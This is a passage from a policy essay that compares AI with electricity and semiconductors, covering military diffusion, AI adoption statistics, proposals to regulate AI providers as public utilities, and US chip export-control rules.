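Ding and Dafoe find all three logics in AI and consider infrastructure the most important. AI can raise productivity in many sectors, but the gains are so spread out and take so long to arrive that private investors cannot capture most of them. They expect an army's lead in AI for image recognition or logistics to be short, because these uses draw on open civilian research, and a lead in complex autonomous weapons to last longer. They wrote before ChatGPT, when leading models cost far less to train, and the case for cumulative advantage in general models has grown stronger since.

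They argue that dependency has received disproportionate attention, mostly in plans to deny China chipmaking equipment. At the time, American firms supplied about half the world market for that equipment. Controls would use that position as leverage against China, but the lost sales could go to competitors in Europe and Japan. That would weaken the American firms, and the leverage depends on their lead.

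The formula's result depends on the kind of access. The benefits of an open-weight model cross borders as soon as someone downloads the file, so nationalization is low even when the model is excellent. Hosted access scores higher. If a Brazilian company uses a model hosted by an American one, Brazil gets much of the benefit, but the United States keeps the revenue and the power to end the service. Weights that the developer keeps secret score highest. A government that wants to protect a national lead therefore has good reason to help companies guard their weights, and a weaker reason to turn away foreign customers.

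Ding and Dafoe warn against moving directly from judging a good strategic to adopting an industrial policy for it. Cost overruns, lobbying for favours and the crowding-out of private investment can do more harm than the neglect the policy was meant to correct.

### How electricity changed armies

Their paper on military electrification examines how a general-purpose technology affects the balance of power between states. Following economists, they define such a technology by three properties. First, it has great scope for continual improvement. Second, it is pervasive, meaning that many industries use it and that they use it for many different things. Every industry uses screws, but only to fasten things together, so screws are not pervasive in this sense. Third, it has strong complementarities, meaning that most of the benefit comes from changes in other technologies and in the way people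 work. For example, factory owners saved little energy by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor, but gained much more when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory.

From this Ding and Dafoe derive three predictions about armies, which they check against the record from the 1870s to the Second World War.

A general-purpose technology should strengthen an army through many modest improvements that are hard to foresee. Electricity brought searchlights, telegraphs, radio and guns that one officer could fire together. Commentators expected death rays, and in 1911 a magazine predicted that the armies of 1950 would send waves of electricity over hundreds of miles to consume everything in their path. Even Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer with more than 130 inventions to his name, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever".

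Much of the effect should also come through industry. Electric motors supplied under 5% of the power in American factories in 1899 and 55% in 1919, and they made mass production possible. Britain had 154 military aeroplanes when the First World War began, and four years later its factories were making 30,000 a year.

Finally, the effects should come late. The first practical dynamos (electric generators) date from the 1870s, but American factories did not see the full gain in productivity until the 1920s. The US Navy could have used radio in 1899 but took about 15 years to adopt it fully, partly because captains did not want orders from shore. Radar did not become decisive until the 1940s.

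### Britain, Russia and the submarine

Ding and Dafoe argue that general-purpose technologies widen gaps in military power, because an army needs engineers, suppliers and repairers across hundreds of applications and can find them only in a strong civilian industry. Other scholars had argued that these technologies narrow the gaps, because private firms develop them and sell them to anyone, so weaker armies can catch up cheaply. Ding and Dafoe call their argument the industrial dependency hypothesis and test it on Britain and Russia.

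Before 1914 the Russian army paid for electrical research, trained scientists, tried to create a domestic industry and bought more electricity than anyone else in the country. But Russia had no leading electrical companies and imported critical parts, and the war stopped the imports. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had 25 telephones. The Germans listened to Russian radio messages, learned the marching orders and took about 100,000 prisoners. Britain, which had a much stronger electrical industry, jammed German signals and broke German codes throughout the war.

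Russia was also poorer and less well organised than Britain, which could explain the gap without any theory of electricity. Ding and Dafoe therefore look at submarines, a new weapon of the same period with few other uses. Russia entered the war with 18 diesel-electric submarines, the best of which matched foreign designs, and used them effectively in the Black Sea. Ding and Dafoe reason that if general backwardness were the whole explanation, Russia should have lagged as badly in submarines.

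The comparison is clever, but it does not cleanly separate electricity from submarines. Submarines ran on electric batteries, and Russia depended on Germany for their engines, so its weakness in electricity also held back its submarines. A study of two countries and one technology is also thin evidence for a general law, and Ding and Dafoe call it a first step.

If this argument is right, foreigners who buy the best AI gain less military strength than the purchase suggests, because they still lack the people and firms to apply it widely. An export ban would then add little to the exporting country's existing advantage. But the argument concerns a country's overall strength, and some uses of AI are narrow. Russia's electric mines were relatively advanced, although the rest of its electrical industry lagged. They damaged two British ships in the Crimean War, and in 1877 Japan sent a delegation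 to learn about them. A small skilled group was enough to produce these mines. Similarly, a few people who want to break into computers with a model like Mythos 5 do not need an industrial base.

Ding later developed the idea into a book on economic power, and Curtis (2026) applies its argument to the rivalry between the United States and China in *Beyond the Frontier*. On this account, the countries that gained most from earlier industrial revolutions were those that best spread new technologies through their economies, whether or not they had invented them. Curtis thinks China now has the advantage because of its long-term planning and its Belt and Road programme of ports, railways and digital links abroad. This inference is less secure than the historical claim, because Curtis does not show that new railways, which make trade easier, also help a factory manager use AI.

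### "AI as normal technology"

Ding and Dafoe date the current wave of AI from the early 2010s. They calculate that if AI follows electricity's timetable, its largest effects on armies might not arrive until around the 2050s, though they note some evidence that such lags are getting shorter.

The best-known argument for a similar lag in the wider economy is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They class AI with electricity and the internet as a "normal" technology, by which they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control and that its transformative effects will take decades. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* summarises the steps each advance must go through. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people choose to use them, and then organisations, laws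 and habits adapt.

Each step has its own speed limit, and better models do not remove the limits on later steps. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, give the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite its obvious drawbacks. They add that a breakthrough in AI's abilities should not count against their view, because it never depended on AI progress slowing down. AI's rapid advance since then therefore does not refute them. Their view should be tested against how widely and deeply people use AI, and whether their work has become more productive.

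### How quickly people and firms are taking up AI

Estimates of how many businesses use AI differ enormously because surveys ask different people different questions (Benaich, *AI adoption in 2026*, 2026). Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* tracks the US Census Bureau's figures, which come from the broadest sample of American firms.

| Survey | Whom it covers | What counts as adoption | Result |
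|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, May–June 2026 (Benaich) | 1,719 respondents in 97 countries, over a third of them at organisations with revenue above $1 billion | Regular use in at least one business function | Nearly 90% |
| Ramp, September 2026 (Benaich) | US businesses whose spending the company Ramp can see | Paying for an AI product that month | 55.9% |
| Census Bureau, September–October 2026 (Kent Applied) | US businesses in general | Any use in the past two weeks | 24.6% |

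The Census figure is the best guide to the whole economy. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) takes Ramp's index to mean that more than half of all businesses pay for AI, but the index covers only firms in Ramp's data, which skews it upward. Because it misses free tools and AI features inside other software, it also undercounts AI use.

The Census figure was 17.3% in November 2025, so it rose by about two-thirds of a percentage point a month. At that pace, half of American businesses would use AI by about the end of 2029. Large firms use it more than small ones. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, calculates from the same survey that use among firms with at least 250 employees rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October, while use among firms with fewer than 50 was between 21% and 24%.

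Short stretches of these data can mislead. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* reported a fall in AI use in late 2025, especially at the largest companies. At the time, the Census Bureau asked only about AI "in producing goods or services". It has since asked about AI in any business function, so the two series are not directly comparable. The new series has climbed all year.

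Electricity was much slower to reach factories. Electric motors supplied 55% of American factory power by 1919, when the dynamo was nearly half a century old. But that figure is a share of total power, while the Census counts any use at all, so a factory with one electric lamp in the office would have counted as electrified by the Census standard.

Measures of how intensively AI is used make its spread look more ordinary. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a study of Census data from the winter of 2025–26, found that 57% of firms using AI used it in three business functions or fewer. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that 62% of people said in May 2026 that they used generative AI, but only a quarter of those users did so every day. CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?* reports that about 55% of American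 workers use AI on the job.

Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, *AI as Normal Technology*, include a calculation that shows how wide use can have small effects. In an earlier survey, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. If AI saves a quarter of the time in those hours, labour productivity rises by 0.125% to 0.875%. AI use has grown since, so the gain today is probably larger. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) still finds clear gains only in narrow tasks, and the evidence for whole economies is early and mixed.

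Economists have an explanation, the J-curve, that also fits electricity. When firms adopt a new technology, they first spend time and money on training and reorganisation, so productivity dips before it rises. CBS News cites MIT research that found such a dip in manufacturing firms that adopted AI. But the dip doesn't show that large gains will follow, because a technology without them would look much the same in its early years.

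So far, the prediction of slow diffusion has been more accurate about AI's results than about its take-up. Firms have started using AI much faster than factories adopted electric power, which makes the 2050s look late for its main effects. But few firms have reorganised their work around AI, and the comparison with electricity holds on that point. Lee Vinsel, a scholar of technology, goes further in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026) and calls the pattern of adoption so far "totally normal, and boring even".

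### What the critics dispute

Critics of Narayanan and Kapoor often grant that AI is spreading gradually. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI's effects may arrive slowly at first without AI being like earlier technologies in any other respect. The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, reduces the dispute to whether AI can eventually do everything a person can, including managing other AIs. Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, criticises their view from the other side and rejects the word "normal" itself.

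theahura's point bears directly on the forecast. Electricity was slow to pay off because people had to redesign factories, retrain workers and invent new machines, and an electric motor could do none of that for them. AI can already write software and training material, and it may learn to plan a reorganisation too. If so, it could do much of the complementary work that took electricity 40 years. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the limits lie outside the technology, so AI cannot remove them by improving itself. That is convincing where a change needs a new law or the agreement of many organisations, as in air traffic control. It is less convincing for a new company with no old habits to change, which could build its work around AI from the first day.

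The speed of diffusion also affects how much economic harm a restriction on access causes. If firms need years to adapt to a new model, foreign customers who lose it for a few weeks, as Anthropic's did in June 2026, lose little output. Uncertainty about future access may do more harm. A company that cannot rely on a model has reason not to reorganise around it, just as a factory owner who expected the power company to cut him off without warning would have kept his steam engine.

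## Electricity: the case for regulating AI as a public utility

Several scholars and campaigners want to regulate AI companies as public utilities, meaning providers of an essential service that must serve everyone in their area on fair terms at supervised prices. Most American states already regulated power companies this way in 1920, with public commissions approving their prices. These rules came about partly because a power company asked for them. They meant that a factory owner who replaced his steam engine with electricity could be fairly sure that the power company would not cut him off arbitrarily. The proposals aim to give a similar assurance to businesses that rely on hosted access to AI models, which currently have none.

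### How American power companies became regulated monopolies

Electric lighting spread through American cities from 1879, sold by competing companies. City councils granted franchises to run wires along the streets, often to several firms. In 1907 some 45 firms had the legal right to serve Chicago, according to Bradley's *The Origins of Political Electricity* (1996).

Samuel Insull, who ran the Chicago Edison Company, wanted this to end. In a speech to the industry's trade association in 1898, he argued that competition frightened investors, which made capital expensive, and that rival firms wasted money on duplicate equipment before they merged anyway. He proposed that one company have exclusive control of a territory and that, in return, public officials set its prices at cost plus a reasonable profit. Most of his fellow executives preferred the existing system until they began to fear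 that cities would take over the power companies. In 1907 the association adopted Insull's plan as the lesser evil. New York and Wisconsin set up strong commissions that year, and by 1915 there were 33 state commissions with authority over electricity.

This exchange is called the regulatory compact. The company gets a protected territory and a fair chance to earn a return on its investment. It must connect everyone in the territory who pays, and charge similar customers the same approved prices. Private companies still serve almost three-quarters of American customers, according to *Cost of Service Regulation of Electricity Distribution Services in the U.S.* (Joskow and Schmalensee, 2024).

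The commission sets prices to cover a company's yearly costs plus a return on its investment. Suppose a company has invested $1 billion in plants and lines and spends $300 million a year on fuel, wages and wear. If the commission allows a return of 8%, or $80 million, the company may collect $380 million a year. If its customers use 4 billion kilowatt-hours in that year, the average price is 9.5 cents per kilowatt-hour. The company earns more by investing more, so the commission also has to judge whether each new plant was necessary.

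Whether the compact helped customers is disputed. Bradley, who ran a free-market energy institute, argues that regulation served Insull and politicians rather than the public. He notes that the average price of a kilowatt-hour had already fallen from 3.36 cents in 1902 to 2.89 cents in 1907, when hardly any state had a strong commission. But the price kept falling after commissions spread, reaching 1.97 cents in 1917, so these figures fit either view. The economist Gregg Jarrell offered stronger evidence against the compact in 1978, when he found that state regulation was associated with a 25% rise in average prices and a 40% rise in profits.

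State commissions also struggled to control companies that operated across state lines. By 1932 eight holding companies controlled three-quarters of the private power industry, and most of their business was outside state regulation, according to the University of Texas Energy Institute's *The History and Evolution of the U.S. Electricity Industry*. In 1935 Congress restricted the holding companies and gave a federal commission the job of keeping wholesale prices "just and reasonable".

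### Electricity for farms

The duty to serve did little for farmers, because companies did not want to build lines where customers were few and poor. In the early 1930s about 90% of urban households had electricity, compared with about 10% of rural ones. The technology was not the obstacle, since nearly 95% of rural families in France and 85% in Denmark had electricity in 1935, according to *Rural Electrification Act 1937* by the American farm broadcaster RFD-TV.

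President Franklin Roosevelt created the Rural Electrification Administration in May 1935. A year later Congress provided $100 million for long-term loans, according to Davis's *Rural Electrification Administration* (2022). Borrowers had 25 years to repay at 3% interest, according to the Encyclopedia of Arkansas' *Rural Electrification*. Many were cooperatives owned by their customers. By 1939 the agency had helped set up 417 cooperatives, which served a quarter of rural households. The share of American farms with electricity rose from 11% to almost 97% by 1960, according to Living New Deal's *Rural Electrification Administration (REA) (1935)*. The loans paid for poles and wires, and farmers paid for the power they used.

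### Competition in Britain

Britain nationalised its electricity industry in 1948, and public bodies generated and sold the country's power for four decades. In 1990 the government broke up the industry and privatised it. Generating companies now compete to sell electricity and households can choose their supplier, but the companies that own the wires remain regulated monopolies. American regulators also moved towards competition. In 1996 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered the owners of long-distance lines to carry competitors' power on terms comparable to those they gave themselves.

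These reforms separated power generation from transmission, two businesses that Insull had joined. It makes little sense to build two sets of pylons side by side, but one grid can take power from many competing stations. Anyone comparing AI to electricity therefore has to specify whether a model is like the wires or like a power station.

### When one supplier is cheaper than two

Economists call an industry a natural monopoly if one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two. If C(Q) is the cost of producing a quantity Q, the condition is:

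C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂), where Q₁ + Q₂ = Q

Suppose a town uses 1 billion kilowatt-hours a year. A network of wires costs $100 million a year however much power it carries, and each kilowatt-hour costs 2 cents to generate. One company can serve the town for $120 million. Two companies that split the customers would each need a network, so together they would spend $220 million, or 83% more. Either customers would pay for the second network or one of the companies would go bankrupt.

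Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, argue that AI does not fit this pattern. They grant that training a model is expensive and answering a question is cheap, but they think the cost of training should be compared with the total cost of serving the market. Their rough figures are $1 billion to train a leading model and $5 billion to run it for its users. The table applies the formula to these numbers, and its last row adds a hypothetical $10 billion of research that each company would have to pay for separately.

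| Case | Fixed cost | Cost of serving everyone | One supplier | Two suppliers | Extra cost of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town grid | $0.10 billion | $0.02 billion | $0.12 billion | $0.22 billion | 83% |
| AI model, training only | $1 billion | $5 billion | $6 billion | $7 billion | 17% |
| AI model, training and research | $11 billion | $5 billion | $16 billion | $27 billion | 69% |

In this simple version AI still meets the formal condition, since two suppliers cost more than one in every row. But better products or faster progress could outweigh a penalty of 17%. Goldstein and Salib add that once the first firm runs out of capacity, a second may be able to add more as cheaply as the first. Their case is weakest on research, because they acknowledge that leading companies spend all their profits and much of their investors' money on it. Which of the last two rows is closer to the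 truth depends on whether that spending is a lasting cost of being in the business or part of a temporary race.

Their other evidence is that latecomers can catch up cheaply. OpenAI spent over $100 million to train GPT-4, the best language model of 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained a much better model for just over $5 million, although that sum excluded earlier research. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given level of capability halves every eight months. At that rate, a $1 billion training run costs $125 million two years later. They argue that nobody would have worried much about railway monopolies if the cost of laying track had fallen that fast.

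### The argument for a duty to serve

The case for treating AI companies like utilities does not depend on natural monopoly. Step by step, it runs:

1. People and businesses increasingly cannot do without frontier models.
2. Only a few companies supply them.
3. Customers cannot protect themselves by switching supplier or building their own model.
4. Where these things are true, a duty to serve customers without unfair discrimination prevents abuse at an acceptable cost.
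5. So companies that supply frontier models should have this duty.

English courts have required innkeepers to accept travellers since at least the fourteenth century, although many towns had more than one inn. A traveller who arrived at night had no bargaining power. Goldstein and Salib's arguments are mostly against letting officials set AI companies' prices and quality, and they are weaker against a simple duty not to discriminate.

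### What reformers propose

Matt Huber and Holly Buck make the comparison directly in Jacobin's *Treat AI Like a Public Utility* (2025), arguing that AI models share enough features with electrical infrastructure for the state to regulate them in the same way. They want large AI systems to offer reasonable rates and access.

Ramzanali and Rajan (2026), in *AI Neutrality*, propose narrower rules based on the American telephone law of 1934, and include a draft statute. A company that sells access to its model could not discriminate unjustly between "similarly situated" customers in price, speed, reliability or the version on offer. It would have to treat its own applications, and those of companies it has invested in, like everyone else's. It could not charge customers for switching to a rival or use their confidential business information to compete with them, and it would have to publish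 its prices and its reasons for refusing service. Officials would not set prices, and the company could still charge more for faster service.

Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) would go further and separate infrastructure from applications. An American law of 1906 barred railways from carrying most goods they had a stake in, which removed the temptation to favour their own freight. Similarly, a company that rents out computing power would not be allowed to sell AI models or applications. Narechania and Sitaraman prefer this to a neutrality rule because it is easier to enforce. An official can see whether a company owns a chatbot, but finding out whether it slowed down a competitor's requests requires an audit. The drawback is that a firm such as Google, which designs chips, rents out computers, trains models and runs a search engine, may work better as a single company.

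Others would start with cloud computing, the renting out of computers in data centres. Tech Policy Press' *Why the cloud should be a public utility* argues that so much depends on a few cloud companies that a fault at one of them can stop essential services. Public Knowledge, an American consumer group, has suggested utility-style rules for cloud infrastructure alongside public investment. Bryson (2026), in *Are AI companies and digital platforms etc new utilities?*, proposes that groups of countries jointly regulate AI companies and share the tax revenue. Countries could join or leave these groups quickly, so that no single country could block the rest.

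The federal power projects of the 1930s also offer a precedent for public supply. Narechania and Sitaraman use the term "public option" for a government service that competes with private ones and so keeps their prices down. They cite a supercomputer that Japan was planning for its AI companies, and the National AI Research Resource, an American plan to give researchers computing power, data and software. They warn that the American plan could end up buying computing time from the same large companies it was meant to offset. Goldstein and Salib doubt that public competitors would achieve much against firms that spend so heavily, though they support state projects with goals the market neglects.

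### Subscriptions for everyone

A government can also pay for citizens' access. British newspapers reported in August 2025 that the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had discussed a deal with OpenAI's Sam Altman to give everyone in the country ChatGPT Plus, at a cost of up to £2 billion. Kyle reportedly balked at the price. That is about £29 a person a year, far less than the usual $240. Estonia's AI Leap programme began in September 2025 with plans to give AI accounts to about 20,000 secondary-school students.

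The essay *Artificial Intelligence for the few* estimates who would need such help, using a United Nations standard that a digital service is affordable if it costs no more than 2% of average national income per person. By that standard, a $20-a-month subscription is affordable where average income is at least $12,000 a year. The $200 tier requires $120,000, which the essay finds no country reaches. The essay concludes that only a handful of rich countries can afford the $20 subscription. This is too pessimistic, since the World Bank classes more than 80 economies as high-income and all of them are above $12,000. The essay also ignores free versions. It is more persuasive about the $200 tier, since a year's subscription would cost more than the average Ugandan's annual income.

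Subsidised AI subscriptions need new funding every year, unlike rural electrification, where a single loan could connect a farm for a generation because power lines last for decades. Subscriptions pay for chip time, which can be used only once, so a government that buys them for its citizens is in effect paying their electricity bills.

### Are frontier models essential?

AI models are essential to some businesses. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, report that nine in ten companies in the summer 2025 class of Y Combinator, a well-known start-up programme, had built their businesses around AI. Nearly all of those depended on models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Spending on access to such models passed $37 billion in 2025, three times the previous year's total.

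The wider economy is not yet so dependent on AI. Most American businesses tell the Census Bureau that they have not used it in the past two weeks, and many of the others could probably get through a day without it, whereas a hospital without power is in danger within minutes. But states did not wait for electricity to become indispensable before regulating it. Most American homes had no electricity in 1907, when New York and Wisconsin set up their commissions. If states had waited, Insull and his competitors would have had longer to decide among themselves how the industry would run.

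### How concentrated is supply?

Ramzanali and Rajan cite an estimate by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, that 40% of business spending on model access in 2025 went to Anthropic, 27% to OpenAI, 21% to Google and 8% to Meta. Antitrust officials often measure concentration by adding the squares of firms' percentage shares, which here gives about 2,830. The 2023 American merger guidelines classify markets above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

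The AI market is concentrated but not settled. OpenAI had half of it at the end of 2023 but lost half of that share within two years, which does not happen to an electricity company in a city it serves. Goldstein and Salib count three or four firms at the frontier and note that each has at some point had a claim to the best model. Ramzanali and Rajan reply that a series of short monopolies can be as bad for customers as one long one, because a lead of a few months may be enough to capture a market that depends on the model. Electricity customers had one supplier because the law gave that company the territory. A government that copied the whole compact for AI would have to abolish existing competition, which even most reformers do not want.

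### Can customers protect themselves?

The best evidence that they cannot is the case of Windsurf, a start-up that makes coding software. By April 2025 its sales had reached a rate of $100 million a year, and its product used a version of Anthropic's Claude by default. In early May the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy the company for $3 billion. Less than a month later, Anthropic gave Windsurf about five days' notice that it was ending direct access to some Claude models. A co-founder of Anthropic said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Some frustrated customers left Windsurf for competitors, and OpenAI never completed the purchase.

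Ramzanali and Rajan's rule would have forbidden Anthropic's refusal to serve Windsurf, and the case shows why a start-up might want such a rule. It is weaker evidence about customers in general, because Anthropic refused Windsurf in the expectation that a rival would own it, and most customers do not belong to rivals. Windsurf also survived under a new owner and came to offer more than 20 models from different companies. Unlike a household, which can't switch to another grid, a software company can send its requests to another provider, though it has to test its product again and may lose some quality.

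Falling prices give customers some protection too. Goldstein and Salib note that in 2025 OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens (words or pieces of words) for o3 and $1.25 for its more capable successor, GPT-5. They add that free open-weight models usually match what the frontier could do about six months earlier.

The policy commentator Leicht, in *Cut Off*, thinks this reassurance misses the point. A model as good as Mythos may be very cheap next year, but he expects its successor to cost more than Mythos does, and a firm needs the best model if its competitors use it. He gives no prices, and GPT-5 was better than o3 but cost less. Still, both claims can be true, because the price of a given level of ability can fall while the price of the newest model rises. Electricity customers don't face this problem, because a kilowatt-hour does the same work every year.

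The supply of cheap alternatives may also shrink. Leicht reports that companies 6 to 9 months behind the frontier have relied partly on distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs to copy much of its ability. Developers now try to prevent it. According to the essay *Against Comparative Advantage*, Anthropic has restricted educational accounts and demanded more proof of identity from start-ups and researchers, and the two latest models in Alibaba's popular open-weight series, Qwen, were not open-weight. In *LLMs should be common carriers*, the blogger vrypan (2026) proposes making distillation a legal right, on the principle that a common carrier, such as a railway, does not control what customers do with what it delivers. vrypan accepts that prices would rise at first, because companies could no longer afford to sell access below cost.

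### Why one more user costs real compute

Hosted AI uses the provider's chips for every request, whereas packaged software runs on the buyer's own computer. A software company can therefore sell its ten-millionth copy at almost no cost, and people in the technology industry often assume that AI will spread the same way. A hosted model produces its answer one token at a time, and each token requires a huge calculation with the model's weights. Chips can process many customers' requests together, so a data centre with spare capacity can serve one more cheaply. When the data centre is full, somebody has to wait or the provider has to find more chips.

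Electricity works in much the same way. Each extra kilowatt-hour burns fuel, and at the busiest hour it may require another power station. On Goldstein and Salib's figures, a company spends about $5 on running a model for every $1 it spends on training it. *Against Comparative Advantage* describes models as "non-rivalrous within compute constraints", and in 2026 those constraints are tight. Leicht reports that leading developers repeatedly run short of chips and cut back what they offer, and that Anthropic has looked for spare capacity even in a data centre owned by its rival xAI.

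AI is more like electricity than software in that its capacity can run short, and this helps the reformers' case in one way. A provider must then choose whom to serve, and it will be tempted to favour its partners. A spokesperson for Anthropic attributed the Windsurf decision partly to "prioritizing capacity". A Federal Trade Commission investigation found that a large cloud company had given an AI developer it partnered with priority over a start-up for access to chips. Ramzanali and Rajan's draft would forbid providers to ration scarce computing power in favour of their affiliates.

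A duty to serve everyone would also require enough capacity to meet peak demand. Power companies can afford to build that capacity because their customers are captive and will pay for it over decades. An AI company's customers can switch to a competitor, so it has no such guarantee of income. If the law obliges it to serve all comers without assuring it the money for more chips, the rule will change who waits for access but won't shorten the queue.

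Capping the price of AI during a chip shortage could prolong the shortage by holding back supply. American regulators set the price of natural gas at the well from 1954, and these controls eventually held back exploration and supply, according to the University of Texas Energy Institute. Congress began to phase the controls out in 1978. Prices rose, companies drilled more, and then prices fell.

### Uniform power and changing models

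A kilowatt-hour is the same whoever generates it. A regulator can state its quality in a few numbers, such as voltage and frequency, and a customer's meter shows how much arrived. Tokens have no such standard, and one company's may come from a much more capable model than another's. A provider whose prices were capped could save money by quietly substituting a weaker model or using less computation on each question. The regulator would then have to regulate quality as well as price, and it would need experts who could agree on what counts as good quality.

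A neutrality rule mostly avoids this difficulty. To find out whether Windsurf got worse service than Anthropic's own coding product, an official only has to compare the two, not decide how good the service should be. Renting out computing power is an easier case still, because an hour on a given chip is much the same in any data centre. Narechania and Sitaraman describe computing power as a commodity that is open to all kinds of uses, like electricity. The electricity analogy therefore supports rules for companies that rent out computers better than rules for companies that train models, which resemble the competing power stations in the British reforms.

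Cost-based pricing also depends on equipment lasting. A power line that costs $1 billion and lasts 40 years adds $25 million a year to customers' bills, before interest. A model that costs the same and is out of date in a year adds the whole $1 billion to that year's bills. A commission often takes most of a year to set a company's prices, and by then the model may no longer be on sale. Goldstein and Salib mainly object that officials would have to decide which improvements are worth paying for, when even leading researchers disagree about what will work. They would rather let many companies make large bets, most of which will fail.

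Regulation may also outlast its purpose. Railways lost much of their monopoly when lorries arrived in the 1920s, but American railway regulation continued for decades. By 2035, a utility commission for AI could be protecting the companies of 2027 from newer competitors, much as Insull wanted utility commissions to protect his company.

### Refusing service

Power companies do not ask what their customers do with electricity, so a forger's printing press gets the same current as a newspaper's. AI companies do look at how their models are used, because customers state or hint at their purpose in their requests. The models refuse some requests, such as those for help with making a weapon. A strict duty to serve everyone would prevent this screening. It would also have required Anthropic to sell Mythos to any paying customer in April 2026, including people who wanted to use it to break into computers.

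Defenders of the comparison can reply that the duty to serve has never been absolute. A utility can disconnect a customer who tampers with the meter, and it can refuse to connect a house whose wiring might start a fire. Ramzanali and Rajan's proposal makes similar exceptions for companies under the control of foreign adversaries, for names on government sanctions and export-control lists, and for fraud, illegal activity and security incidents. The wording needs work, because the draft lists things that the law does not *require* a provider to do, including "protect against malicious" activity. Read literally, this excuses a provider from guarding against criminals but does not permit it to cut them off, though Ramzanali and Rajan plainly intend to allow that.

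The reply works well for ordinary misuse. A provider that closes a known fraudster's account is doing what utilities do, and it can be held to the same standards of published reasons, notice and a chance to appeal. RUSI found these safeguards missing from tiered access.

The utility analogy works less well for the most dangerous abilities. An inspector can see bad wiring, but nobody can see whether a person asking about a software flaw intends to fix it or exploit it. The harm from bad wiring also usually doesn't spread beyond neighbouring houses. And a utility must serve everyone unless it has a reason to refuse, whereas Anthropic gave access to Mythos only to those it had reason to trust. The draft statute doesn't say which presumption applies to a new model. It also doesn't define "similarly situated", so a company could argue that the phrase doesn't cover an unknown start-up and a vetted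 security firm.

A neutrality law with these exceptions would also not apply when the government itself restricted a customer. It would have protected Windsurf from Anthropic in 2025, but not the foreign nationals who lost access to Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, because the Commerce Department had ordered the company to stop providing it.

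## Semiconductors: how governments control a concentrated supply chain

The US Commerce Department learned most of what it knows about controlling AI from controlling chips. Before its June 2026 order about Anthropic's models, it had spent almost four years writing and revising rules on which processors American firms may sell to China. People who want to license models in the same way assume that the chip rules worked, and for reasons that also apply to models.

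### Chokepoints in chipmaking

Sastry and colleagues attribute the appeal of controlling hardware to four properties. Large AI projects are easy to detect because they need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. Chips are physical objects, so sellers can withhold them from a buyer. Officials can count chips and measure their speed. And a handful of companies dominate several steps of production. Each of these steps is a chokepoint, meaning whoever controls its few suppliers controls the product.

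Engineers first design an AI chip with specialised software. A factory then uses light to print the design onto a disc of silicon, and the finest patterns require a machine that uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The manufacturer then mounts the finished processor beside stacks of very fast memory.

| Step | Main suppliers | Home country |
|---|---|---|
| Designing AI chips | Nvidia, with 80–95% of the market | United States |
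| Chip-design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | United States, Germany |
| EUV printing machines | ASML alone | Netherlands |
| Machines that coat silicon for printing | Tokyo Electron, with most of the market | Japan |
| Making the most advanced processors | TSMC, with about 90% | Taiwan |
| Fast memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |

The market shares for Nvidia and TSMC come from *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, an essay by the AI policy think tank IAPS. The essay attributes the concentration to cost and difficulty, which keep competitors from seriously challenging the leaders.

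No country is home to the whole semiconductor supply chain. The United States extends its export controls abroad through foreign direct product rules, which cover products made in other countries using certain American technology, software or equipment. Advanced chip factories everywhere use American machines, so these rules reach TSMC in Taiwan.

### The October 2022 rule and its test of performance

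The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) set out the first broad controls on chip exports to China. BIS argued that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens. It began requiring licences to export the most powerful chips, computers containing them, and certain equipment for making advanced chips to China, and said it would refuse most applications.

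The rule also covered people, requiring Americans to get a licence to help Chinese factories make advanced chips, even if they did not know what the chips were for. BIS reasoned that China deliberately mixes civilian and military industry, so an engineer often could not tell which a factory served.

To decide which chips are powerful enough to need a licence, officials calculate a score that BIS now calls total processing performance (TPP):

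TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate steps the chip can perform each second. In each step the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and these steps make up most of the computation in training or running an AI model. The formula multiplies by 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number being multiplied. Chips process short numbers faster than long ones, so multiplying by bit length makes the speeds comparable.

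Nvidia's H100, a leading processor of 2022, performs about 494.75 trillion of these steps a second on 16-bit numbers. Its score is 2 × 494.75 × 16 = 15,832, more than three times the threshold of 4,800.

In 2022 a chip needed a licence only if it could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia soon legally sold China the H800, which calculated as fast as the H100 but had slower connections to other chips.

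### The 2023 revision

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed the connection test a year later. Any data-centre chip with a score of 4,800 or more needed a licence. The rule also added a test of performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a score of 1,600 or more needed a licence if its density was at least 5.92.

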